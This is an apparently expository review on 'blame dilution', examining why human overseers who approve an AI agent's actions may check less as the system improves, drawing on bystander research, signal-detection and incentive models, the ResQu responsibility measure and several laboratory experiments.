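# Blame dilution in human supervision of AI agents

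## What human overseers are for, and how their sense of responsibility might shrink

Blame dilution is a drop in a person's sense of responsibility for an outcome because a machine, its maker or other people share the task. It has become a practical worry as AI agents spread. These are AI systems that act towards a goal, such as by running commands or sending messages, rather than only giving advice. Laws, companies and AI developers commonly rely on a human in the loop, which means a person must approve a system's action or decision. The worry is that this overseer stops checking once a capable system makes the result feel like somebody else's responsibility.

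For example, a software developer at a subscription company might use an AI agent to rewrite the billing code. Before each risky action, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the developer to approve that one action. By eleven o'clock, the developer has approved forty-nine of these, all harmless. The fiftieth is for an edit to the function that calculates what a customer owes. The agent correctly reports in its summary that the tests pass, but the new code also counts cancelled charges as money owed, and no test covers that case. The developer reads the summary and clicks approve, and a few hundred customers get bills for things they cancelled.

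### Catching errors and answering for them

The company put the developer there to catch the agent's mistakes and to answer for the ones that get through. In *Humans in the Loop*, legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind when requiring a human in an automated process, from slowing the process down to preserving somebody's job. They include correction and accountability among these roles, and complain that policymakers rarely specify which one they want.

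Human correction can help a lot even when people do it badly. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system named MIDAS accuse benefit claimants of fraud with no human involved, and a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% of the accusations were wrong when a human reviewer took part. That rate is still very high, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, but the difference suggests that reviewers caught some of the errors.

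Accountability requires much less, since a company can discipline the person whose name is on the approval whether or not that person could have prevented the harm. Crootof and colleagues think it fair to hold overseers responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Overseers who lack these may end up in what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking blame that would otherwise fall on the system and its makers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem as a design fault, in which badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

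Supervisors can also feel less responsible while making fewer errors. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants acting as drone supervisors chose more accurately but felt less responsible for a crash when a decision aid narrowed their options to one.

So an organisation can get one job done without the other, and it matters which one it measures. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The developer's fiftieth click left a name in the log, but by that standard it was worth nothing because it was a nominal sign-off, an approval without a check that could have changed the decision.

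### Three senses of responsibility

"The developer was responsible for the wrong bills" can mean at least three things.

Causal responsibility is how much the developer's own contribution determined the outcome. The developer could have refused the edit, but someone who would have approved any edit had almost no effect on the outcome beyond what the agent had already decided. Douer and Meyer (2019) argue in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that the human's causal responsibility will be small whenever a system's abilities greatly exceed the human's, even if the human formally holds a major role.

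Felt responsibility is how much the developer believes they are answerable for the incorrect bills. The developer may feel little responsibility because the agent wrote the code, the tests passed, a large company sold the agent, and a manager told everyone to use it.

Attributed blame is how much other people hold the developer at fault. The manager sees in the log that the developer approved the edit. The customers, if they ever learn the developer's name, will not care how good the agent usually is.

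In this example the overseer has little influence on the outcome and feels little responsibility for it, but is heavily blamed, so the three don't have to rise and fall together. An overseer whose real influence has shrunk may be right to feel less responsible, and the remedy would then lie more in redesigning the job than in changing the overseer's attitude.

### The hypothesis and where it comes from

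The hypothesis is that a more capable system makes its overseer feel less responsible, that the overseer therefore checks less, and that more errors get past as a result. Any of these steps could fail. People might feel fully responsible and still not check, or check carefully and still miss the errors.

The phrase "more errors" also needs care, because a better agent makes fewer of them. Suppose an agent errs once in 20 actions and the overseer catches 80% of the errors, so that one error gets through in every 100 actions. If a better agent errs once in 200 actions and the overseer catches only 20% of the errors, one gets through in every 250 actions. Customers are better off even though the overseer has become much worse at the job. The hypothesis is therefore about vigilance, the share of errors that a person would catch if they occurred, and a low count of accidents cannot confirm or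 refute it.

The idea that people feel less responsible when they share responsibility comes from social psychology. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in separate rooms overhear, by intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the emergency before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The samples were small, with 13 to 26 people in each condition. Darley and Latané called the mechanism diffusion of responsibility, in which the pressure to act and the potential blame no longer fall on any one person. A related finding, social loafing, is the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It may be the better model for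 an overseer, whose work requires steady effort rather than a response to a sudden emergency.

In the seizure experiment, Darley and Latané inferred the loss of responsibility from behaviour. When they asked participants afterwards what they had been thinking, the answers did not differ between conditions, and those who knew of other listeners said that it had made no difference to them. Darley and Latané also suggested that listeners might fail to act because each could assume somebody else was already helping. That is a belief about whether help is needed, and a person can hold it while feeling entirely responsible.

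More encouragingly, the later study *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of real public conflicts in several countries and found that bystanders usually intervene. They did so in nine out of ten conflicts, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts*, although the count included gestures as slight as a calming touch. This is compatible with Darley and Latané's result, because a group can still be likely to provide help when each member is less likely to act. They give the chance that at least one of *n* onlookers helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the chance that any one of them does. With five onlookers at 31% each, that chance is about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. A lone developer supervising an AI agent has nobody else to compensate for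 a weaker sense of responsibility, unless the agent or another tool catches the error.

The analogy is also loose because overseers, unlike the students, have an assigned duty, and no cry for help alerts overseers to a faulty edit.

### Other reasons for checking less

Researchers often describe approvals like the fiftieth as automation bias, the use of a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It produces omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, where the person follows wrong advice. The term describes a pattern of behaviour without specifying its cause, which could be diluted responsibility or several other things.

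An experiment with a coding agent illustrates how hard the causes are to separate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six small Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 10 of 36 of these silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They had little idea whether they had checked enough. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they had rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better guides, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

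**Rare errors.** As an agent improves, its errors become harder to spot simply because there are fewer of them. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise, makes this precise. In the version that Douer and Meyer use, an ideal observer should raise the alarm only if the evidence is more likely under "error" than under "no error" by at least the factor

β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss),

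where *p* is the proportion of cases that are errors. If both mistakes cost the same, β is 1 when half the actions are wrong. When one action in fifty is wrong, it is 49. An overseer who follows this rule perfectly, and cares a great deal, will still miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. A high enough cost for a miss pulls the threshold back down.

The coding study may show something similar. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it deserves little weight, but it fits the idea that a single success is enough to lower people's guard.

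**Fading attention.** People are bad at staying alert for rare events, and they get worse the longer they work, regardless of who is answerable. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." In the experiment, physiological arousal declined over the session while detection improved, so fatigue cannot have been the main influence there. However, the session had only six short tasks, which makes it a poor guide to a full working day.

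Checking takes time, so overseers can justifiably check an agent less after it has been right forty-nine times. One interviewee said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked only high-value work. That is a sensible way to spend limited effort, and an overseer who does it has not necessarily stopped feeling responsible for the result. This trust becomes a problem when the fiftieth action is riskier than the ones that earned it.

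Some overseers lack the means to judge an agent's work, however hard they try. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier research: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Of these, it concentrates on what a user interface can support. Diluted responsibility would mainly damage the intentions. A well-intentioned person can still fail on the others for lack of time, skill, information or a working stop button. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The way the work is presented also matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a wordy log of a computer-using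 agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

### Evidence that could separate them

All of these explanations predict less checking, so evidence that people approve things with little scrutiny doesn't favor any one of them. They differ in what should make people start catching problems again.

| Explanation | Change that should raise the share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Diluted responsibility | Make one named person answerable, with the system and its errors unchanged |
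| Rare errors | Plant more errors in the stream |
| Fading attention | Shorten the shifts or add breaks |
| Justified trust | Raise the stakes, or show the overseer that the agent fails more than they thought |
| Lack of means | Give more time, training or clearer information |

Real interventions tend to change several of these factors at once. Between their two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had fared, and detection then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants may have felt more answerable after seeing their failures, but they had also learned that the agent makes hidden mistakes and had gained practice. The questionnaires after each task covered workload, thoroughness and confidence but not responsibility, so we cannot tell from the study which of these caused the improvement.

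A more informative study would measure felt responsibility and error detection in the same people. If the hypothesis is right, people who feel less responsible should catch fewer planted errors than equally skilled people who are given the same errors to find. Even then, causation could run the other way, because checking carefully may make people feel more responsible for the result. Conscientious people may also score high on both measures for reasons unrelated to the machine.

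Experiments that vary accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it, avoid part of this problem. The experimenter keeps the error rate, time and information the same for all overseers, tells half of them that they will have to explain their approvals, and compares how many errors each half catches. If the accountable half catches clearly more, the others could have caught more too, so the rarity of errors and a lack of means can't fully explain their misses. This would not quite prove that responsibility had been diluted, because having to explain oneself also gives overseers more reason to avoid misses, including those who had reasonably judged that more checking wasn't worth the effort. Adding a third group that is paid a bonus for every error caught can help separate the two explanations. If the bonus works just as well without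 changing how responsible overseers feel, a weak sense of responsibility probably wasn't what held them back.

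## Models of how much checking pays and how much of the outcome is the human's

Whether more checking is worth the effort depends on a handful of quantities. The rule below is a made-up illustration and comes from no study. A self-interested overseer checks an action when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, *s* the share of that loss the overseer expects to bear, and *c* the cost of checking. The share *s* can take the form of discipline, lost pay or a bad conscience, as long as the overseer would give something up to avoid it.

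Suppose the billing agent gets 2% of its edits wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error costs $5,000, and a check takes $20 of the developer's time. Each check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 on average, but the developer will check only if *s* is above 0.25. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the average saving is $8, and checking doesn't pay even for a developer who would bear the whole loss. If the cost of an uncaught error then rises to $50,000, the saving is $80 again and the threshold returns to 0.25.

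An approval log therefore doesn't show whether a developer who approved without looking skipped a wasteful check or a worthwhile one. When a check saves $8 and costs $20, skipping it is efficient, and the company should prefer that the developer do something else. When a check saves $80, each skipped one costs the company $60 on average, and skipping it because *s* is only 0.1 is a true case of diluted blame. Making the developer more answerable should help in the second case, but in the first it could only produce wasteful checks, and only if the penalty exceeded the loss itself.

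Because *p* and *s* multiply, a developer who thinks the agent errs half as often as it does will behave like one who expects to bear half as much of the loss. Forty-nine harmless approvals are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Even if the developer had properly checked all of them, the 95% confidence bound would still allow an error rate of about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 clean checks.

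### Better systems and the price of vigilance

A rule like this makes behaviour change abruptly. With a $5,000 loss and *s* at 1, the developer checks every edit when the error rate is above 0.5% and none when it is below. If the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, the developer stops checking, and the share of edits that go out wrong rises from 0.12% to 0.4%. The company's average cost per edit, including checks and losses, still falls from $26 to $20. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker and an institution that want different things. It finds similar jumps and attributes them to the cost of verification rather than to any particular formula.

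*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checks of varying length. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it, and *D* the time lost later if it slips through. Checking saves time on average only when the system's error rate is above κ/(*D* − *R*), which is 0.85% when κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *D* is 600. Above that threshold, a worker who follows the best policy checks a worse system for longer, so that errors always slip through at 0.85%. A better system therefore makes the work faster, but it doesn't reduce the errors that slip through until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

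Lijo's worker counts all of the later loss from missed errors. If the worker expected to bear only a quarter of it, the same formula would put the threshold at about 3.6%. With a system that errs 10% of the time, this worker would check for about 5 minutes instead of 12 and miss roughly four times as many errors. Over-trust also leads to less checking and more missed errors. Lijo calculates that a worker who believes the system to be ten times as reliable as it is can finish each task about 12 minutes sooner but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this prediction only on AI reviewers, so how far people follow it is an open question.

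Under this rule, the personal stake that makes a $20 check worthwhile, *s* × *L*, rises as errors become rarer, from $1,250 at an error rate of 2% to $12,500 at 0.2% and $125,000 at 0.02%. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a related result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* for workers whose effort the employer cannot see. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and workers don't mind risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

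They propose that the employer plant errors at a chosen rate and pay a bonus for each one caught. The reward for effort then depends on the planting rate and the bonus, however good the AI is. This works only if workers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

In earlier work, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that a rational company may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension between a system's accuracy and its user's effort. In all of these models, workers have less incentive to check because there is less to find, even if they feel just as responsible.

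A cheese factory in Israel provides a real example of efficient inattention. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied alerts that tell an operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for flushing with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels, while going to look when the tank is empty costs 750 in lost production. Operators estimated that, without the sensor, they could tell a full tank from an empty one 90% of the time. But when an operator thinks an alert is false, the chance that the tank holds milk is still only about 0.2%. The expected loss from flushing it is therefore about 11 shekels, much less than the expected loss from checking, so the best policy is to obey every alert. Douer and colleagues conclude that an operator who does so has no causal responsibility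 for the outcome, although managers at the factory assigned the operator a good deal.

### Measuring the human's share

That zero comes from the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, which Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed to measure how much of an outcome is the human's own contribution. It rests on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

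H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where the sum runs over every value that *X* can take. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A choice that goes the same way 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a choice that always goes the same way has none. The conditional entropy H(*X*|*Y*) is the unpredictability that remains in *X*, on average, for somebody who already knows *Y*. With *X* as the human's choice and *Y* as the machine's output,

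responsibility = H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*).

The score is zero if the machine's output is enough to predict the human's choice perfectly, and one if the output doesn't help predict it.

If a machine flags 10% of items for rejection, and a human follows it 80% of the time whether or not it has flagged the item, the human rejects 26% of all items and H(*X*) is 0.83 bits. Given the machine's output, the human's choice is still an 80–20 split, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the score is about 0.87. More than two-thirds of the human's rejections are of items that the machine had passed, which helps explain why the score is so high for someone who mostly follows the machine. For a human who follows the machine 99% of the time, H(*X*) is 0.49 bits, of which only 0.08 are unexplained by the machine's output, so the score is about 0.16.

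(The formula has an equivalent form, (H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*))/H(*X*), where H(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two taken together. Equation 1 of Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper subtracts H(*X*) instead of H(*Y*). This is a slip, and it would turn the 0.87 into 0.44.)

Douer and Meyer predict scores by assuming an ideal overseer who knows how good the machine is and combines its verdict with independent evidence. They rate the human and the machine by sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between the average readings for good and bad items. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the ideal overseer's share of the outcome is below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. These figures hold only if the overseer and the machine's designers give the same relative weight to mistaking good items for bad and bad items for good.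 An overseer whose priorities differ greatly from the designers' should rely on the machine less, even when it is much more sensitive.

### Two experiments on a simulated factory line

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. Participants acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. They also saw a classification system's verdict, shown as a red or green square. They gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Every participant worked with two systems for 100 items each, and the last 50 counted.

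In the first experiment, 60 students each used a weak system and a strong one. Half saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half saw hard ones. In the second, 30 students used two strong systems on the hard rectangles. One system had priorities that matched the students' point scheme. The other caught nearly every defect but also flagged about two-thirds of the good items.

| Participants' own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Rated own contribution (1–7) |
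|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong, matching priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the predicted shares correlated at 0.98 with the measured shares, which correlated at 0.94 with the participants' ratings. The averages in the table also give a correlation of about 0.98 between the predicted shares and the ratings. These correlations use only six group averages, which hide the differences between individuals. Predicted and measured shares can also differ widely despite a high correlation. When poor classifiers used a strong system with matching priorities, the model predicted a share of 12%, but they took 46% in one experiment and 43% in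 the other.

Those participants overrated their own judgment and overruled the system too often. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. This counts against the expectation that people give up when a machine is better than they are. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports something similar. People gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, yet they also made less effort when the AI was confident.

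The experiments are a weak test of vigilance, though. Four items in ten were defective, participants got feedback after every decision, and the evidence was in plain view, so they never had to decide whether looking was worth the effort.

Douer and Meyer's ratings of subjective responsibility also need careful interpretation. Each rating is the average of a participant's answers to three questions about how much they had used the system, relied on it and needed it. These answers measure contribution, and a person who says they mostly went with the machine can still feel fully answerable for the result.

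A more direct question was whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when aided by the system. In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the weak system. For the strong system, it averaged 5.0 among participants who classified well and 4.3 among those who classified poorly. This is some evidence that better machines lower people's sense of human responsibility, but the question was about a human in general. Participants had also been told to compare the two systems' performance and contribution, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Their ratings of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed.

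### What an average share leaves out

The ResQu score measures the overseer's influence, whether or not that influence does any good. The overseer who departs from the machine's advice 20% of the time would still score 0.87 if those departures were random. An overseer who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would score zero, despite reversing every decision.

A low share does not excuse the overseer either. An overseer who stops reading and approves whatever the machine recommends will have a measured share of zero, but only because of their own neglect, just as a lifeguard who sleeps through a shift has little influence on who drowns. The predicted share is a fairer guide because it depends on what a competent and attentive person could have added. Douer and Meyer also separate causal responsibility from role responsibility, which covers the duties a person must answer for.

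Entropy also does not measure stakes. With a machine that flags 10% of items, an overseer who departs from it once in a thousand items scores about 0.02. If that one departure prevents a million-dollar loss, the overseer is worth $1,000 per item, and removing them because of the low score would be a mistake. A developer overseeing an AI agent may be in the same position. Their yes or no to a proposed edit can add at most one bit, while the agent has already chosen among an enormous number of possible edits. The developer's share of the finished code, measured by entropy, will therefore be tiny, even if a single refusal would have spared hundreds of customers a wrong bill.

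The model also assumes that the human and the machine behave consistently over time. Fatigue and learning violate that assumption, so an analyst would have to recalculate the score for different parts of a shift.

For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures: the human's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the chosen action was given that information. In their example, a machine reports a signal, and the machine is somewhat better than the human at detecting signals. The chance of a signal is 72% on the machine's evidence alone and 1% on the human's evidence alone. Combining the two gives 8%, so the human rejects the report, but the signal turns out to be real. The human supplied 79% of the information in this case, despite being the weaker detector, and the decision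 was entirely reasonable even though it was wrong.

The measure of reasonableness takes what the person knew as given, which is a serious gap when the complaint is that an overseer didn't look. If a developer approved the fiftieth edit without opening it, knowing only that the agent is nearly always right, the approval was reasonable given what the developer knew. Whether it was reasonable not to open the edit depends on how much effort checking it would have taken and how much harm that could have prevented.

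## Laboratory experiments on how responsible overseers feel

Douer and Meyer's contribution ratings are not a good measure of how responsible people felt. Faas and colleagues asked about this more directly. They analyzed data from 274 people who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone that was bound to crash in the end.

### The drone experiment

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying itself, alongside readings such as battery level and wind speed. Thirty seconds in, a sound signalled trouble, such as a broken camera or an obstacle ahead. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one. For three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. A fourth group kept all six.

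The action that would save the drone was available in each of the first nine videos, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. Those last three groups did not differ measurably. The one-option group also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and that they understood it less.

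This all-or-nothing pattern is surprising, because each option removed reduces the overseer's influence. Suppose overseers use all six actions equally often, and the AI's selection doesn't help predict which of the remaining actions they will pick. By the ResQu formula, their share of the decision is 1 with six options, 0.77 with four, 0.39 with two and 0 with one. An earlier experiment, which *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews, did find a gradual effect, with people's sense of control over their actions strongest with the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. Faas and colleagues had fewer than 70 people per group and asked a single question about responsibility, so they could have missed small drops between six options and two.

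The one-option group's low rating was fair, because they could only take the one available action or do nothing, and neither would have saved the drone. It therefore isn't clear that they were avoiding responsibility. The other groups' higher ratings are harder to justify, since they couldn't have prevented the crash either. Presumably many of them believed that another button would have worked.

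The drop in overseers' responsibility was not clearly matched by a rise for anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. In the abstract, Faas and colleagues write that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but in the results they report a significant overall effect and a difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Their wording does not make clear which of these two groups rated the AI as more responsible. Participants rated each party separately, so responsibility could fall for one without rising for another.

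The one-option group also decided faster and saved more drones, as expected, since the only available action was always right. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and warn against pseudo-choices that exist only to make the overseer feel responsible. A permission prompt could be either a meaningful choice or a pseudo-choice. Much like the one-option screen, it presents a single action to approve or refuse, but refusing a bad edit to the billing code does prevent the harm. If refusing mainly stalls the task and annoys a manager, the developer may feel that approval is the only option.

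*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports how other feelings changed over the ten rounds. After the first round, the one-option group rated their autonomy about 0.45 points lower than the six-option group on a seven-point scale. By the ninth round, the gap was about 0.88. The gap in how meaningful they found the work also grew, from about 0.3 to 0.7. Participants rated their responsibility only once, at the end, so it could have been low from the start or fallen over the rounds.

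### Working beside Bobby

Psychologists have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling events through one's own actions, much more than overseers' sense of responsibility. The two are related, but a person can feel in control of something trivial without feeling responsible for it, or feel responsible for something they could not control.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, had people stop a growing circle by pressing a key. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if they waited until it turned red. They worked alone in some blocks and with a virtual partner called Bobby in others. Bobby, shown as a smiling face on the screen, could also stop the circle. It was a simple program set to act in 30% of trials, and only when the circle had grown large. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues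 added blocks in which Bobby only watched.

After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers also measured sense of agency indirectly through temporal binding, the tendency for the gap between a deliberate action and its effect to seem shorter than it is. In this task, a tone sounded at the keypress and the circle changed colour up to 1.25 seconds later. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. Their score was this estimate divided by the true length of the gap. A lower score means stronger binding, which researchers commonly take as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

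| Condition | Control, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Timing score, first experiment | Timing score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 72 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | – | 70 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The analysis included 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, and used only the trials that participants stopped themselves. They pressed the same key with the same effect in both conditions, but felt less in control when Bobby could have acted instead. Their timing scores, however, indicated a stronger sense of agency with Bobby. For a gap of 800 milliseconds, the scores in the first experiment correspond to estimates of about 784 milliseconds alone and 728 with Bobby.

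The fall in control ratings is better supported than the timing result. Even with both experiments combined, the timing data were only about three times as likely if Bobby had an effect as if he had none. Timing scores also did not differ significantly between Bobby acting and Bobby watching. There is therefore good evidence that Bobby had to be able to act to affect the ratings, but only weak evidence that this was true for the timing.

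*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), a press account, reports that participants felt less responsible. However, the participants rated control rather than responsibility, and a task with growing circles gave them little to feel responsible for. The virtual agent, Bobby, was also given more personality than most software has. Dolan quotes the researchers as saying that Bobby was supposed to feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle in time.

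### Why the two measures can disagree

One reason researchers don't simply ask people is that the question "Did you do that?" can seem bizarre when there is no other candidate, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency*. But researchers disagree about what temporal binding measures. Some experiments have found it when one event causes another without anyone intending it, which suggests that it may reflect a belief about cause and effect more than a feeling of agency.

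Le and colleagues think the two measures pick up different processes. People who wonder whether Bobby will step in find it harder to decide when to act, and afterwards they judge that they had less control. But Bobby also gives them an extra choice, since they can leave the circle to him. Acting when they could have held back and having to tell their own actions from his may both tie the action more closely to its effect. Le and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

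The two measures agreed in an older experiment. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. At successively higher levels, the system took over the choice, then the dialling, and finally the button, leaving participants only to watch. With each step, participants felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre, and the gap between command and result seemed longer.

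The third level, where the system had prepared everything and the human pressed a button, is close to a permission prompt. People at this level felt they had caused less than when they dialled in the heading themselves, but more than when they only watched. Their ratings were broadly accurate, because automation had taken real work and choices away from them. This loss may also explain why the measures agreed here, unlike with Bobby, where people kept their part of the task and gained a choice.

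Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found the reverse of the Bobby result. In their second study, which analysed 47 people, participants told a computer to move a game character that collected or lost points. The arrow keys let them choose the direction, while the space bar made the computer choose at random. The computer then announced "left" or "right", and the character moved. Participants' time estimates showed binding between the keypress and the announcement, but none between the announcement and the movement. When asked directly, however, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and mostly denied it if they had not.

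The second gap began with the computer's voice, not the participant's action, so the missing binding is weak evidence that participants felt detached from the result. Their explicit answers are more relevant to AI agents. They accepted that they had caused what a machine did on a specific instruction, but denied causing what it had selected on its own. A developer who asks an agent to "fix the billing code" leaves nearly every detail to the agent, which is closer to pressing the space bar than to giving a specific instruction. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that prompt people to reflect on their responsibility, because an immediate feeling of agency may not arise by itself.

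### Partners and the brain's response to outcomes

*Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people feel less control in company partly because their brains process outcomes differently, and not only because they later excuse bad results. The researchers recorded brain activity while participants took actions that led to larger or smaller losses, sometimes with another person present who could also act. Participants felt less agency when the other person was there, even though it was always obvious who had caused each outcome. Their feedback-related negativity was also weaker, which Beyer and colleagues interpreted as reduced monitoring of the results. This electrical brain response appears about 200 to 300 milliseconds after an outcome, according to *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*.

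This is the closest these experiments come to showing reduced attention. But it concerns attention to an outcome that has already happened, whereas an overseer has to look for an error before it does damage.

A follow-up gave only partial support. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, scanned the brains of 20 people as they stopped a balloon from bursting, either alone or with a supposed co-player. Participants rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale when the co-player could act, whether they lost many points or few. That counts against strategic excuse-making as the explanation, because it should be strongest after bad results. When the outcome appeared, visual areas were less active with the co-player present, but frontal areas were not, contrary to what Beyer and colleagues had expected.

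The partners in both of these experiments were supposedly human. In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues ran a similar balloon task with a small toy robot. Le and colleagues report that people again felt less in control beside the robot, but that a later experiment found no such effect with a mechanical pump. People may share control only with something that seems to have intentions, but in *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university as the Bobby study, working with any partner lowered control ratings, even when the partner was described as a preprogrammed computer.

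A machine might still dilute responsibility less than a human colleague does. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people imagined working at a bank where their two-member team had made a harmful lending mistake and nobody could tell whose fault it was. On a 100-point scale, people assigned themselves more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was human (48 versus 41 in the first study, 59 versus 48 in the second and 56 versus 45 in the third). Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see the AI as having limited autonomy, because it works within limits others have set, and so see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise.

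This is compatible with the Bobby result because the studies made different comparisons. Le and colleagues compared having a machine partner with having no partner, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a machine partner with a human one. People could feel less responsible when they share a task with an AI than when they work alone, but more responsible than when they share it with a person. The bank employees were also imaginary, and people may find it easier to accept blame for an imagined mistake than for a real one.

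### From feeling to checking

The drone experiment could not show whether people who feel less responsible miss more errors. In the first nine videos, the AI never removed the right action, so participants had no faulty restriction to detect, and the tenth video had no correct answer.

In *Give Me a Choice*, among people with at least two options, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. But participants learned after every video whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel autonomous. Those who found the work more meaningful took slightly longer to decide but were no more accurate.

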